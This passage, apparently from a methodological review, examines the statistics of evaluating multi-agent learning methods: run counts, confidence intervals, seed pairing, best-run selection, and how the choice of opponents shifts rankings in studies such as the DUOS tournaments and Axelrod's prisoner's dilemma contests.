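Comparing two methods is harder still. If both succeed half the time and each gets three runs, their success counts will differ by two or more in 22% of comparisons (14 of 64 equally likely outcomes). One of two equally good methods would then appear to succeed at least three times as often as the other, or to be the only one that works. With ten runs each, a gap of seven or more successes would appear in only 0.3% of comparisons.

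Even the most extreme result possible with three runs per method is inconclusive. Suppose method A succeeds in all three runs and method B in none. Given three successes in total, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them this unevenly. Three successes can fall among six runs in 20 ways, and two of these give all the successes to one method, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method, a result of 4 to 0 gives p = 0.029. The Overcooked result of 4 successes in 25 runs against 1 in 25 gives p = 0.35.

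Average scores have the same weakness. With three runs, and assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the mean, not the familiar two. LOLA's average of −1.17 in the prisoner's dilemma had a standard deviation of 0.34. With that much variation, the interval would be:

| Training runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.84 |
| 5 | ± 0.42 |
| 10 | ± 0.24 |
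| 50 | ± 0.10 |

Full cooperation and full defection are only 1 point apart on this scale, so three runs would have given almost no information about where LOLA lies between them. Foerster and colleagues also plotted the final policy of every run, which shows how consistently the agents learned tit-for-tat.

Three runs are still common. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, introduced D-BOS, a method that shapes what other players believe about an agent's hidden role. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with BBM, which rewards deception directly. These are the win rates in Avalon, a game of hidden identities, for the three training seeds, with the best-scoring version of D-BOS:

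| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| BBM | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| D-BOS | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Sane and colleagues conclude that BBM underperforms PPO and that hard-coded deception is brittle. But BBM's best run beat all three PPO runs, and the 95% interval for PPO's lead is about −0.28 to 0.48. The evidence for D-BOS is stronger because its worst run beat the best run of either rival. The interval for its lead over PPO is about 0.04 to 0.38, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, which three runs can't confirm.

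In Rescue-the-General, another of the researchers' games, D-BOS won 20.5% of matches when it looked three steps ahead and 6.6% when it looked five steps ahead. They explain the drop with their theory that errors accumulate over longer horizons. But the standard error of the higher figure is 13.8 percentage points, about as large as the drop, so the drop may be due to chance.

### A hundred runs

Shcherbinin and colleagues ran the largest ablation among these studies. They tested four versions of a learning rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 training runs each. The plain version is a naive learner. The others add a correction for the agent's own future learning, a correction for its partner's learning, or both.

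| Version | Runs that reached cooperation | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Own-learning correction only | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Partner-learning correction only | 32% | 23.7% to 41.7% |
| Both corrections | 37% | 28.2% to 46.8% |

Correcting for the partner's learning clearly helps, because chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 32%. It is unclear whether the own-learning correction adds anything, because the difference between 32% and 37% is 5 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 18. The researchers also treat the two versions as indistinguishable.

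Before starting, an evaluator can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. That is about 40 runs to tell 8% from 32%, and about 1,400 to tell 32% from 37%. With 100 runs each, the chance of detecting the smaller difference was only about 12%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs, so the evaluator should first decide how small a difference would matter.

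Even 1,400 runs may be practical in matrix games, but that many often isn't practical for neural networks. The neural-network experiments in the same paper took about 350 GPU-hours for 600 runs, or 35 minutes per run. At that rate, comparing two methods would take about 47 GPU-hours with 40 runs each, and more than 1,600 GPU-hours with 1,400 runs each.

Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap. In Stag Hunt, the plain version succeeded in 27% of 100 runs, with an interval up to 36.4%, and the version with both corrections succeeded in 42%, with an interval down to 32.8%. These intervals overlap, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. An interval for the difference itself is a better way to compare the methods.

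### Perfect separation with five runs

de Curtò and de Zarzà compared three regimes: no restrictions on the language model's messages, a simple filter, and their own governance system. With five runs per regime, governance beat the unrestricted regime on autonomy, fairness and two other scores, and its worst run was better than the unrestricted regime's best on each of them.

A Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the runs, gives p = 0.0079 for this result, the lowest value possible with five runs per group. The ten ranks can be divided between the two groups in 252 ways, and only two of these separate the groups perfectly, so p = 2/252.

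However, the researchers made 15 comparisons, and making more comparisons increases the probability that at least one looks significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0033. No result with five runs per group could have met that limit. With six runs per group, perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/924, or 0.0022, which would have met it.

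Failing the correction is therefore weak evidence against the difference. The researchers point instead to the size of the differences, which ranged from about 5 to 11 standard deviations. Autonomy hardly needed a test, because the governance system weakens every message by 30% and makes its effect fade faster, and the simulation calculates autonomy from the agents' accumulated influence. The comparison between governance and the simple filter is more uncertain, as governance led on the paper's combined score by 0.737 to 0.726, with p = 0.22 before any correction.

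### Using the same seeds for both methods

An evaluator can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by training both methods with the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition. If two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across n seeds, and their results on the same seed have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated difference is

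(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

If two conditions have equal standard deviations and their results on the same seeds have correlation ρ, pairing the runs by seed multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, ten paired seeds give the same precision as 100 unpaired ones. Independent seeds correspond to ρ = 0, and a negative ρ makes the paired estimate less precise than the unpaired one.

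Sharma compared paired and unpaired analyses in a simulated economy where a government learns tax policy, with and without the option of paying a universal basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the objectives, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is full equality. The interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed, which shows a clear reduction. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and leaves the result inconclusive.

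Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, while the basic income only shifts results within that regime. Pairing runs by seed might help less with opponent shaping, which is meant to change which equilibrium the agents reach. It may also help little when two methods have different network architectures or use random numbers in a different order, because the same seed then produces unrelated draws. The evaluator can calculate ρ from the finished runs and report it.

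Shcherbinin and colleagues used the same 100 seeds for all four versions. When each run either succeeds or fails, only the seeds on which two versions had different outcomes help to tell them apart. McNemar's test checks whether one version succeeded on more of these seeds than chance would explain. The paper gives only the totals for the prisoner's dilemma, but these limit the test's possible results.

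The p-value for the difference between 32% and 37% is lowest if the version with both corrections succeeded on five seeds where the other failed, and never failed where the other succeeded. It is then 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so no pairing of these runs could bring it below 0.05. For the difference between 8% and 32%, even the least favourable pairing gives p = 0.0002.

Pairing matters more in Stag Hunt, where the p-value for 27% against 42% could range from 0.00006 to about 0.09, depending on how the individual outcomes pair up. The researchers also tested a grid of 441 starting points. The two corrections turned 72 of them from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, and none changed in the other direction. If the 100 seeds behaved similarly, the p-value is near the low end of the range.

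With very few runs, a paired test can be less useful than an unpaired one. If one method wins on all five shared seeds, a paired test that only counts wins gives a p-value of 0.0625, while the unpaired Mann–Whitney test can give one as low as 0.0079. Pairing helps most when the evaluator uses the size of each difference, as Sharma does.

### Keeping the best run

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each type of agent five times per kitchen layout and kept the run with the highest return at the end of training, to reduce the chance that a poor random seed would spoil the result. The result therefore measures the best of five runs rather than a typical run. If a method succeeds in 8% of runs, the best of five succeeds 34% of the time, and if it succeeds in 32% of runs, that rises to 85%.

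Keeping only each method's best run can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A scores 0.6 in every run, while each run of method B has an equal chance of scoring 0.9 or 0. A has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.45. With five runs each, B's best run beats A's 97% of the time.

Selection matters less for the cooking study's main question, which is whether an agent can learn to represent its partner's abilities without a component designed for that purpose. One good agent is enough to show that it can. The paper also reports that these representations are much weaker when the agent cannot influence what its partner does. Comparing ways of training like this requires several runs of each. The five layouts provide some repetition, but results from all the runs would have been stronger evidence.

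If someone plans to train five agents and use the best, the unit is a batch of five runs, and measuring how much the result varies takes several batches. The evaluator should also choose the best run on one set of matches and score it on another, because the top score in a noisy comparison is usually due partly to luck. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided this second bias by testing the chosen agents with partners they had not trained with.

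### Testing for two groups

*Coopetition-Gym v1* withdrew its claim of two groups because of a dip test. The test measures the largest gap, called the dip, between the cumulative distribution of the runs and the nearest distribution with one peak. For those 30 runs, the dip was 0.055 (p = 0.88).

The test is good at finding large, well-separated groups. If two groups are both tightly packed, the dip is about half the smaller group's share of the runs. An even split of 30 runs would give a dip of about 0.25, which is unmistakable, and a split into 24 and 6 would give about 0.10, which the test would probably detect. But if only three of the 30 runs were cooperative, the dip would be about 0.05, smaller than the dip that gave a p-value of 0.88. The test could therefore miss the second group when a method cooperates in 8% of its runs.

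The groups are harder to detect when results vary more within each one. If two groups are equally large and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has only one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

In the same paper, the split was large in a game called PlatformEcosystem. Average returns for four algorithms were 59% to 93% lower in a ten-seed extension than in the original seven-seed experiment. The runs seemed to fall into a low group, with returns around 3,000, and a high group, with returns from about 42,000 to 117,000. If so, the first seven seeds were mostly in the high group, and seven runs were too few to reveal the other outcome.

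With 16 runs per algorithm, the dip test supported two groups of runs for MATD3 (p = 0.0036) and MADDPG (p = 0.0050), but not for M3DDPG (p = 0.35), whose runs also looked split. The researchers claimed two groups only where the test supported them. To reach 16, they pooled runs trained with different reward rules, so the groups may partly reflect those rules rather than chance differences between runs. They consider about ten runs enough to use the test and 16 a comfortable number.

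### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

A bootstrap interval does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator draws S runs at random from the S existing runs, allowing repeats, calculates their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these means. The evaluator must resample whole runs, because resampling individual matches would again treat matches from one run as independent. For several games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend resampling runs separately within each game.

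The bootstrap resamples only the outcomes that occurred, so if all three runs succeed, every resample contains only successes. The bootstrap interval is then 100% to 100%, while Wilson's is 44% to 100%. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. With five runs, as in the simulations of de Curtò and de Zarzà, they are typically only about 63% as wide as the standard interval for a bell-shaped distribution, and with three runs about 37% as wide.

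The interquartile mean can hide rare cooperation, as it would have done in Overcooked, because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs. If every run scores either 0 or 1, the interquartile mean is 0% when the success rate p is below 25%, 100% when p is above 75%, and (p − 0.25)/0.5 in between.

Applied to the prisoner's dilemma ablation, with success as 1 and failure as 0, this would change the results considerably:

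| Version | Success rate | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 8% | 0% |
| Own-learning correction only | 8% | 0% |
| Partner-learning correction only | 32% | 14% |
| Both corrections | 37% | 24% |

The plain learner would appear never to cooperate, and the uncertain 5-point difference between the last two versions would double to 10 points. A method that defects in a fifth of its runs would look perfectly cooperative. When some runs may end in cooperation and others in defection, the success rate with a Wilson interval and a plot of all the runs are more informative.

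### What counts as a run for a language model

A language model with fixed weights has finished training before the evaluation begins, so playing more matches with it doesn't add training runs, even with different random seeds. Repeating a match at a temperature above zero, which makes word choice partly random, measures σ_match for that model and prompt only.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50-round matches against copies of themselves at a temperature of 0.7, with 10 or 15 repeats. In a prisoner's dilemma whose prompt named the game and asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every repeat. Because their results did not vary between repeats, a thousand more would have added almost no information.

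But the result depended heavily on the prompt. The constant cooperation continued when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. They also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Some of these games were dilemmas, and no model settled into constant cooperation in any of them.

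For a claim about how a model behaves in social dilemmas generally, prompts and games take the place of training runs in the variance formula. With P prompts and R repeats of each, the variance is σ_prompt²/P + σ_match²/(P·R). Playing one match in each of 15 differently worded games reduces both terms, whereas repeating one prompt 15 times reduces only the second.

Using 48 games also lets us put an interval on how often a model plays close to an equilibrium in games generated the same way. The largest Qwen model did so in 42% of the 48 games (Wilson interval roughly 29% to 56%), and the larger Llama model did so in none (0% to 7%).

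Repeats are still useful when a model's choices vary, but the sample size should be counted in matches, not rounds. When Qwen2.5-32B could reason privately before each choice in the prisoner's dilemma, its average distance from mutual defection was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means constant cooperation. The standard deviation over ten matches was 0.94, close to the largest possible value, so some matches were probably almost all cooperation and others almost all defection. The 500 rounds in those matches may therefore provide little more information than ten independent observations, one per match.

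Some researchers, such as Garcia Segura and colleagues, fine-tune a language model to play these games, so their studies have training runs in the usual sense. Repeating matches with one fine-tuned model does not show whether fine-tuning again with a new seed would produce the same behaviour.

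## Choosing the opponents

A tournament score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents entered. If u(i, j) is what method i earns per round against opponent j, the score of method i is

S(i) = Σ wⱼ u(i, j),

where wⱼ is the weight of opponent j and the weights add up to 1. Most evaluators give every opponent the same weight. This may look neutral, but if three of ten opponents are variants of one method, that method in effect has a weight of 30%.

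Adding an opponent can reverse the ranking of two methods even if neither changes how it plays. Suppose method A leads method B by an average of d points a round across n opponents. B overtakes A if it outscores A by more than n × d points a round against the new opponent. With five original opponents and a lead of 0.1 points, a difference of just over 0.5 points a round is enough.

### The DUOS tournaments

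Lee and colleagues ran one tournament for each of five games. They scored each method by averaging its results against the other entrants, with equal weight for each opponent, and no method played against itself. The entrants differed between games, and only four methods played all five. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the update rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Entrants | DUOS | SHAPER | M-FOS | Naive learner |
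|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 8th |
| Matching Pennies | 7 | 2nd | 1st | 5th | 7th |
| Chicken | 7 | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 2nd |
| Stag Hunt | 7 | 5th | 3rd | 1st | 6th |
| Coin Game | 5 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Mean scaled score | | 0.815 | 0.713 | 0.614 | 0.391 |

DUOS came first overall, although it won only one of the five games. The overall ranking uses scores scaled within each game, from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

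### One entrant more or less in Chicken

Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to Chicken after computing the first scores, and they report the results with and without it. They also report the score of every pairing, so anyone can recalculate the ranking for a different set of opponents. The last column of the table shows the recalculated ranking without LOLA-OM. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are versions of LOLA and POLA that estimate the opponent's policy from its actions.

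| Method | Without SHAPER | All seven entrants | Without LOLA-OM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 (1st) | 1.52 (3rd) | 1.34 (6th) |
| LOLA-OM | 1.78 (2nd) | 1.49 (4th) | – |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3rd) | 1.56 (1st) | 1.39 (4th) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (4th) | 1.53 (2nd) | 1.36 (5th) |
| POLA-OM | 1.60 (5th) | 1.34 (6th) | 1.51 (3rd) |
| M-FOS | 1.60 (6th) | 1.34 (7th) | 1.53 (2nd) |
| SHAPER | – | 1.35 (5th) | 1.57 (1st) |

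Including SHAPER among the opponents moved Reciprocator from third to first and DUOS from first to third. SHAPER mostly drives straight, so an opponent gets 1 point by swerving and 0 by also driving straight. Reciprocator averaged 0.82 points against SHAPER and DUOS averaged 0.07. Against the other five opponents combined, DUOS earned 0.54 points more than Reciprocator, so the 0.75-point gap against SHAPER put Reciprocator ahead.

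Removing LOLA-OM nearly reverses the ranking, moving SHAPER, M-FOS and POLA-OM from the bottom three places to the top three. These methods mostly crashed into LOLA-OM and earned about 0.5 points a round or less against it, while DUOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner each earned between 2.3 and 2.5.

In Chicken, driving straight is worthwhile only if enough opponents swerve, so an evaluator can report how common a type of opponent must be to change the ranking. If the other opponents share the remaining weight equally, DUOS scores higher than Reciprocator when SHAPER's weight is below about 13%, and Reciprocator scores higher when it is above that. SHAPER's actual weight was one sixth, or 17%. In Stag Hunt, however, adding SHAPER did not change the order of the other six methods.

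### Scaling by the best and worst entrant

To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues scaled the scores in each game as

(score − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score).

The choice of opponents affects a scaled score twice, because it changes both the agents' average scores and the two ends of the scale. Adding SHAPER to the agents playing Chicken lowered the naive learner's average from 1.64 to 1.53 points a round but raised its scaled score from 0.196 to 0.868. M-FOS came last both times, and its average fell further, from 1.60 to 1.34. The naive learner's lead over M-FOS therefore grew from 0.04 to 0.19, while the gap between first and last stayed at about 0.2.

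This change raised the naive learner's mean over the five games by 0.13. The scaling also makes small differences in one game count as much as large differences in another. The gap between first and last place was 0.22 points a round in Chicken and 0.64 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the scaling turns both into a gap of 1.

Fixed reference points prevent the second effect, in which a lower raw score becomes a higher scaled score. If the reference points were Chicken's lowest payoff, 0, and its highest, 4, the naive learner's scaled score would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.38 when SHAPER joined. The entry list would still affect the raw score.

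### Removing one opponent at a time

A leave-one-out check removes each entrant in turn and recalculates the ranking. It requires no new matches, only the table of pairwise scores. The most revealing removal in the prisoner's dilemma is the naive learner, since several other methods are designed to exploit such learners:

| Method | All nine entrants | Without the naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 (1st) | 1.93 (1st) |
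| LOLA-OM | 1.96 (2nd) | 1.83 (2nd) |
| SHAPER | 1.94 (3rd) | 1.72 (4th) |
| M-FOS | 1.91 (4th) | 1.63 (5th) |
| POLA-OM | 1.79 (5th) | 1.51 (7th) |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 (6th) | 1.53 (6th) |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 (7th) | 1.72 (3rd) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (8th) | – |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 (9th) | 1.47 (8th) |

When the naive learner is excluded as an opponent, Reciprocator rises from seventh to third, almost level with SHAPER. Reciprocator had earned only 1.08 points a round against the naive learner, while DUOS earned 3.96 and M-FOS 3.88. DUOS stays first, but its lead over LOLA-OM falls from 0.22 to 0.10. DUOS had earned 23% of its points against the naive learner, one of its eight opponents.

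DUOS also stays first in the prisoner's dilemma if any one of the other seven opponents is missing. Its first place across the five games is less secure. It survives the removal of six of the eight other methods, but not the removal of Reciprocator or LOLA-OM:

| Method removed from every game | DUOS | SHAPER | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocator | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
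| LOLA-OM | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Reciprocator affects the result mainly through the scaling of scores. It finished far behind in Stag Hunt, which made the differences among the other methods look small. Without it, DUOS and the naive learner have the lowest scores in that game and are almost tied, and DUOS's scaled score falls from 0.73 to 0. The resulting 0.02 gap between SHAPER and DUOS is too small to separate them, given the variation between training runs, but SHAPER's lead without LOLA-OM is large. The evidence that DUOS is the best entrant in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is the best overall.

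### Kingmakers in Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod noticed that two entries in his first tournament, Downing's and Graaskamp's, largely determined the order of the leading programs, and he called them kingmakers. Eight of the programs were "nice", meaning that they did not defect first, and they earned about 600 points a match from each other. They differed mainly in their scores against the kingmakers. According to the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reproduce, tit-for-tat earned 597 points against each kingmaker. Of the other seven nice programs, only one earned more than 310 against Downing's, and none earned more than 433 against Graaskamp's.

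That table allows the same leave-one-out check:

| Entries removed | Winner, points per match | Tit-for-tat, points per match |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tit-for-tat, 504 | 504 (1st of 15) |
| Downing | Nydegger, 509 | 498 (2nd of 14) |
| Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi, 514 | 498 (2nd of 14) |
| Both | Nydegger, 515 | 490 (8th of 13) |

Tit-for-tat therefore needed both kingmakers to win. Removing one entry at a time (a leave-one-out check) shows that the win is fragile, but understates how far tit-for-tat could fall. If some opponents are similar to each other, this check can miss the problem entirely, because a near-copy of the removed entry stays in the field.

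Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and had the three group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. The program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30.0%, and another nice program, listed as S&R, won 24.8%. When only the eight nice programs played each other, S&R won and tit-for-tat tied for last.

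These results rest on small differences in score. The nice programs each scored about 4,200 points, with fewer than ten points between first and last. The two most frequent winners both beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is exactly the score a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. They probably did well in the finals largely because the match length was announced. The kingmakers are a stronger reason to doubt that tit-for-tat is the best general strategy, because removing them lowers its score by 25 points a match relative to the new winner's.

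Tit-for-tat's win in the second tournament was more robust. Knight and colleagues reran that tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. They then calculated who would have won if up to four more strategies had entered, using every combination of 209 newer strategies. Tit-for-tat won in 85% of the possible fields with one extra entry (177 of 209), 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

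Even with four additions, the original 63 programs made up 94% of the field. They cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, which suited a strategy that cooperates with cooperators. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, the average cooperation rate was 63%. The best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th, and tit-for-tat ranked below it.

### Random opponent pools

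Evaluators can draw many sets of opponents at random instead of picking one by hand. In Glynatsi and Knight's simulations, tit-for-tat played 5,114 tournaments of fixed length without noise. Its median normalised rank was 0.34, or about 35th place out of 100. Its rank varied widely with the opponents, so a single tournament could have made it look very good or rather poor.

A median also doesn't show how much a strategy's results vary. Glynatsi and colleagues compared tit-for-tat with Gradual, which punishes each new defection with a longer series of defections. Gradual usually ranked better, but its results were more often very good or very bad than tit-for-tat's. Someone entering a single tournament against unknown opponents may care about the bad results as much as the median.

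When opponents are drawn at random from a library of strategies, the result still depends on what the library contains. If a fifth of the library is variants of one strategy, those variants will make up about a fifth of the average field. Exact copies are also easy to miss. Glynatsi and Knight discovered only after collecting their data that EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, which ranked 14th and 15th in one type of tournament, were the same strategy.

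### Training opponents and test opponents

The evaluator of a learning method chooses one set of opponents for training and one for testing. If the two sets overlap, the method may score high only because it has learned to beat those particular opponents.

Harper and colleagues trained strategies to maximise their payoff against part of a library of strategies, then ranked them in a tournament of 176 strategies from that library. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best of them earned 2.955 points a round, compared with 2.857 for the best strategy designed by a person. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions of the tournament. Harper and colleagues note that the best parameters depend on the pool of opponents.

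The tournament of 272 strategies partly tests whether this success carries over to new opponents, because it added Axelrod's original programs to those in the library. Trained strategies still took 11 of the top 13 places. But the winner's score was only 2.802, and Omega TFT, a human-designed variant of tit-for-tat, rose from 12th in the library to third. About three quarters of the field came from the library, so the result is modest evidence that the trained strategies generalise.

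The training opponents can also determine whether a method learns to cooperate at all. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could use the whole history of a match to play the prisoner's dilemma in 100-round matches. In the main experiment, each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against fixed policies that remember only the last round. The researchers drew each fixed policy's five cooperation probabilities at random. The agents had to work out from their opponent's play whether it was a learning agent or a fixed policy.

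Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues found this with both learning algorithms they tried, over ten training runs. Agents trained on the mixture also ended up defecting if they knew from the start who their opponent was.

The researchers explain this in three steps, each with its own experiment. First, an agent that meets many different opponents learns to adapt within a match. Second, this adaptability makes the agent exploitable. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. Third, when two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

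For one algorithm, the comparison without fixed policies also removed pretraining on random policies, so it changed two things at once. The separate experiments make the explanation more convincing than the comparison alone. They also suggest that an evaluator who trains one method on a mixed pool and another only in self-play may mistake the effect of the pool for a difference between the methods.

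The version of M-FOS in Lee and colleagues' tournament had trained against naive learners, and its scaled self-play score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.005, almost the lowest. A second version that increasingly trained against another M-FOS learner scored 1.028, slightly above DUOS, which had trained partly in self-play from the beginning.

### Entrants that collude

Equal weighting also rewards anyone who can enter many programs. A 20th-anniversary tournament in 2004 allowed several entries per participant. According to Glynatsi and Knight, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 strategies that could recognise each other and cooperated to raise the score of one member. The team's strategies took the top three places. Glynatsi and Knight report 233 entries in total, while Rapoport and colleagues report 223.

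A simplified calculation shows how strong this tactic is. Suppose a field of 223 programs includes a team made up of one chosen program and 59 helpers. The helpers always cooperate with the chosen program, which always defects against them, and the whole team defects against outsiders. The chosen program gets 5 points a round from each helper. An outsider gets at most 1 from each team member, so even with full mutual cooperation with all 162 other outsiders, it averages at most 2.46. The chosen program beats that score if it averages 1.54 against the outsiders.

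The Southampton result is therefore evidence about the entry rules more than about how to play against strangers. Limiting each participant to one entry would have prevented it, but an evaluator can accidentally cause the same distortion by including several versions of one method.

### Held-out opponents

The most direct way to avoid testing agents against opponents they trained with is to keep some opponents out of training. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, does this for grid games. A developer trains a group of agents in a game. The evaluator then places some of them among agents they did not train with and measures how much reward the trained agents receive.

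The developer should not use the held-out opponents to tune the method either, because opponents used to choose settings are no longer really held out. The choice of held-out opponents again determines how much weight each kind of opponent gets in the test score.

Random policies like those of Weis and colleagues can supply unlimited new opponents, but they test cooperation poorly. Averaged over all such policies, the opponent cooperates in half the rounds in the long run whether the player always cooperates or always defects, so always defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and always cooperating earns 1.5. A useful held-out set needs enough opponents that reciprocate, as well as some that exploit, and the evaluator should report results for each kind separately.

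### Weights that ignore copies

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates the weights from the results. The evaluator treats the table of pairwise results as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a method to play for them. The evaluator then finds an equilibrium of this game, usually a mixture of methods, and scores each method by its average result against that mixture.

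Nash averaging keeps copies of an agent from changing the scores, as rock, paper, scissors shows. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each of the three averages 0 against the others. If a second copy of scissors is added and all opponents are weighted equally, rock's average rises to 1/3 and paper's falls to −1/3. Nash averaging splits the original weight of scissors between the two copies, so all scores stay at 0.

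The method is much harder to apply to social dilemmas, which are not zero-sum. One option is to use the difference between the two players' scores, which is zero-sum. But the equilibrium then favours defection, for the same reason that counting wins does.

The other option is to use each player's own payoff, but then there may be several equilibria, and the ranking can depend on which one supplies the weights. In a 20-round match, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each and two always-defect players earn 20 each. When the two strategies meet, tit-for-tat earns 19 and always-defect 24. A field of only tit-for-tat and a field of only always-defect are therefore both equilibria. Tit-for-tat wins by 60 to 24 if the first supplies the weights, but always-defect wins by 20 to 19 if the second does.

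Later methods, such as the deviation ratings that Marris and colleagues proposed in 2025, extend the protection against copies to games that are not zero-sum. These methods still need a rule for choosing among equilibria, and they cannot account for opponents that nobody entered. Ignoring copies is also wrong if most agents in actual use run the same software, because that software should then have a large weight.

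### Worst-case opponents

A method's result depends much less on the entry list when the method is tested against an opponent trained to exploit it. Lee and colleagues also used such exploiters to train DUOS, over six rounds in each matrix game it trained on. In Matching Pennies, this reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS beat all six opponents instead of three. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be chance.

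In games that are not zero-sum, low exploitability does not always mean good play. The DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma had an exploitability of 0.020 in Chicken, while a rule trained on Chicken had 0.885. The rule trained on Chicken still earned more in the tournament, because it swerved instead of crashing. Exploitability measures what the exploiter gains, and in Chicken a player can improve its own result while giving the opponent a large gain. Evaluators should therefore also report the method's own payoff against its exploiter.

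### Self-play as a separate score

Including self-play, where a method is matched against itself, also changes how much each opponent counts towards the method's score. Kretz tested the effect of self-play with the eight deterministic strategies that remember only the opponent's last action. In an elimination contest with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat won with self-play and always-defect won without it. With the usual payoffs, always-defect won in both cases. Self-play counts for more in a small field, where it may be one match in eight, than in a field of 200.

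Lee and colleagues report self-play separately, and its ranking is very different from the tournament's. Averaged over the four games that are not zero-sum, DUOS had a scaled self-play score of 0.97, Reciprocator 0.60, the naive learner 0.47, M-FOS 0.46 and SHAPER 0.33. SHAPER was second in the overall tournament ranking but last in self-play. Averaging self-play with the other matches would hide that SHAPER does well against others but badly against itself.

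Two copies from the same training run may cooperate only because they have learned the same habits. Lee and colleagues therefore also paired DUOS agents from different training runs in the prisoner's dilemma, and these agents learned to cooperate in much the same way.

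## Adding published methods as baselines

Most of the baselines in these comparisons are methods that other researchers published. The evaluator has to rerun them from the released code or rebuild them from the paper, and the copies may perform worse than the originals.

A weak copy of a published method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a new method averages 2.2 points a round, and a rival averages 2.4 on runs where its training works and 1.4 on runs where it fails. A faithful copy of the rival that works on 90% of runs averages 2.3 and beats the new method, but a copy with one wrong setting that works on only half its runs averages 1.9 and loses. In a tournament, the error also affects the other entrants' scores, because they all play the weak copy.

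If the original researchers made only three runs and were lucky on all of them, even a correct copy of their method will usually score below the published result. The evaluator can't distinguish this from a copying mistake by the score alone, but comparing each method with its own published result before ranking it at least reveals that something is wrong.

### Pass marks written in advance

Lee and colleagues ran checks of this kind before their tournaments. For each method, they started from the original settings, looked for a published result in a comparable setting, and wrote down what would count as reproducing it. Then they trained the method with new seeds. Depending on the outcome, the method entered the tournament, entered with a flag, or stayed out. Some methods, such as M-FOS in Stag Hunt, had no comparable published result to reproduce.

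If the standard a copied method must meet isn't set in advance, an evaluator who is comparing it with their own method could accept a weak copy, which is easy to beat, and find fault with a strong one.

These are the main checks:

| Method and game | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | Within 0.1 of the published −0.51 | −0.48 and −0.47 | Entered |
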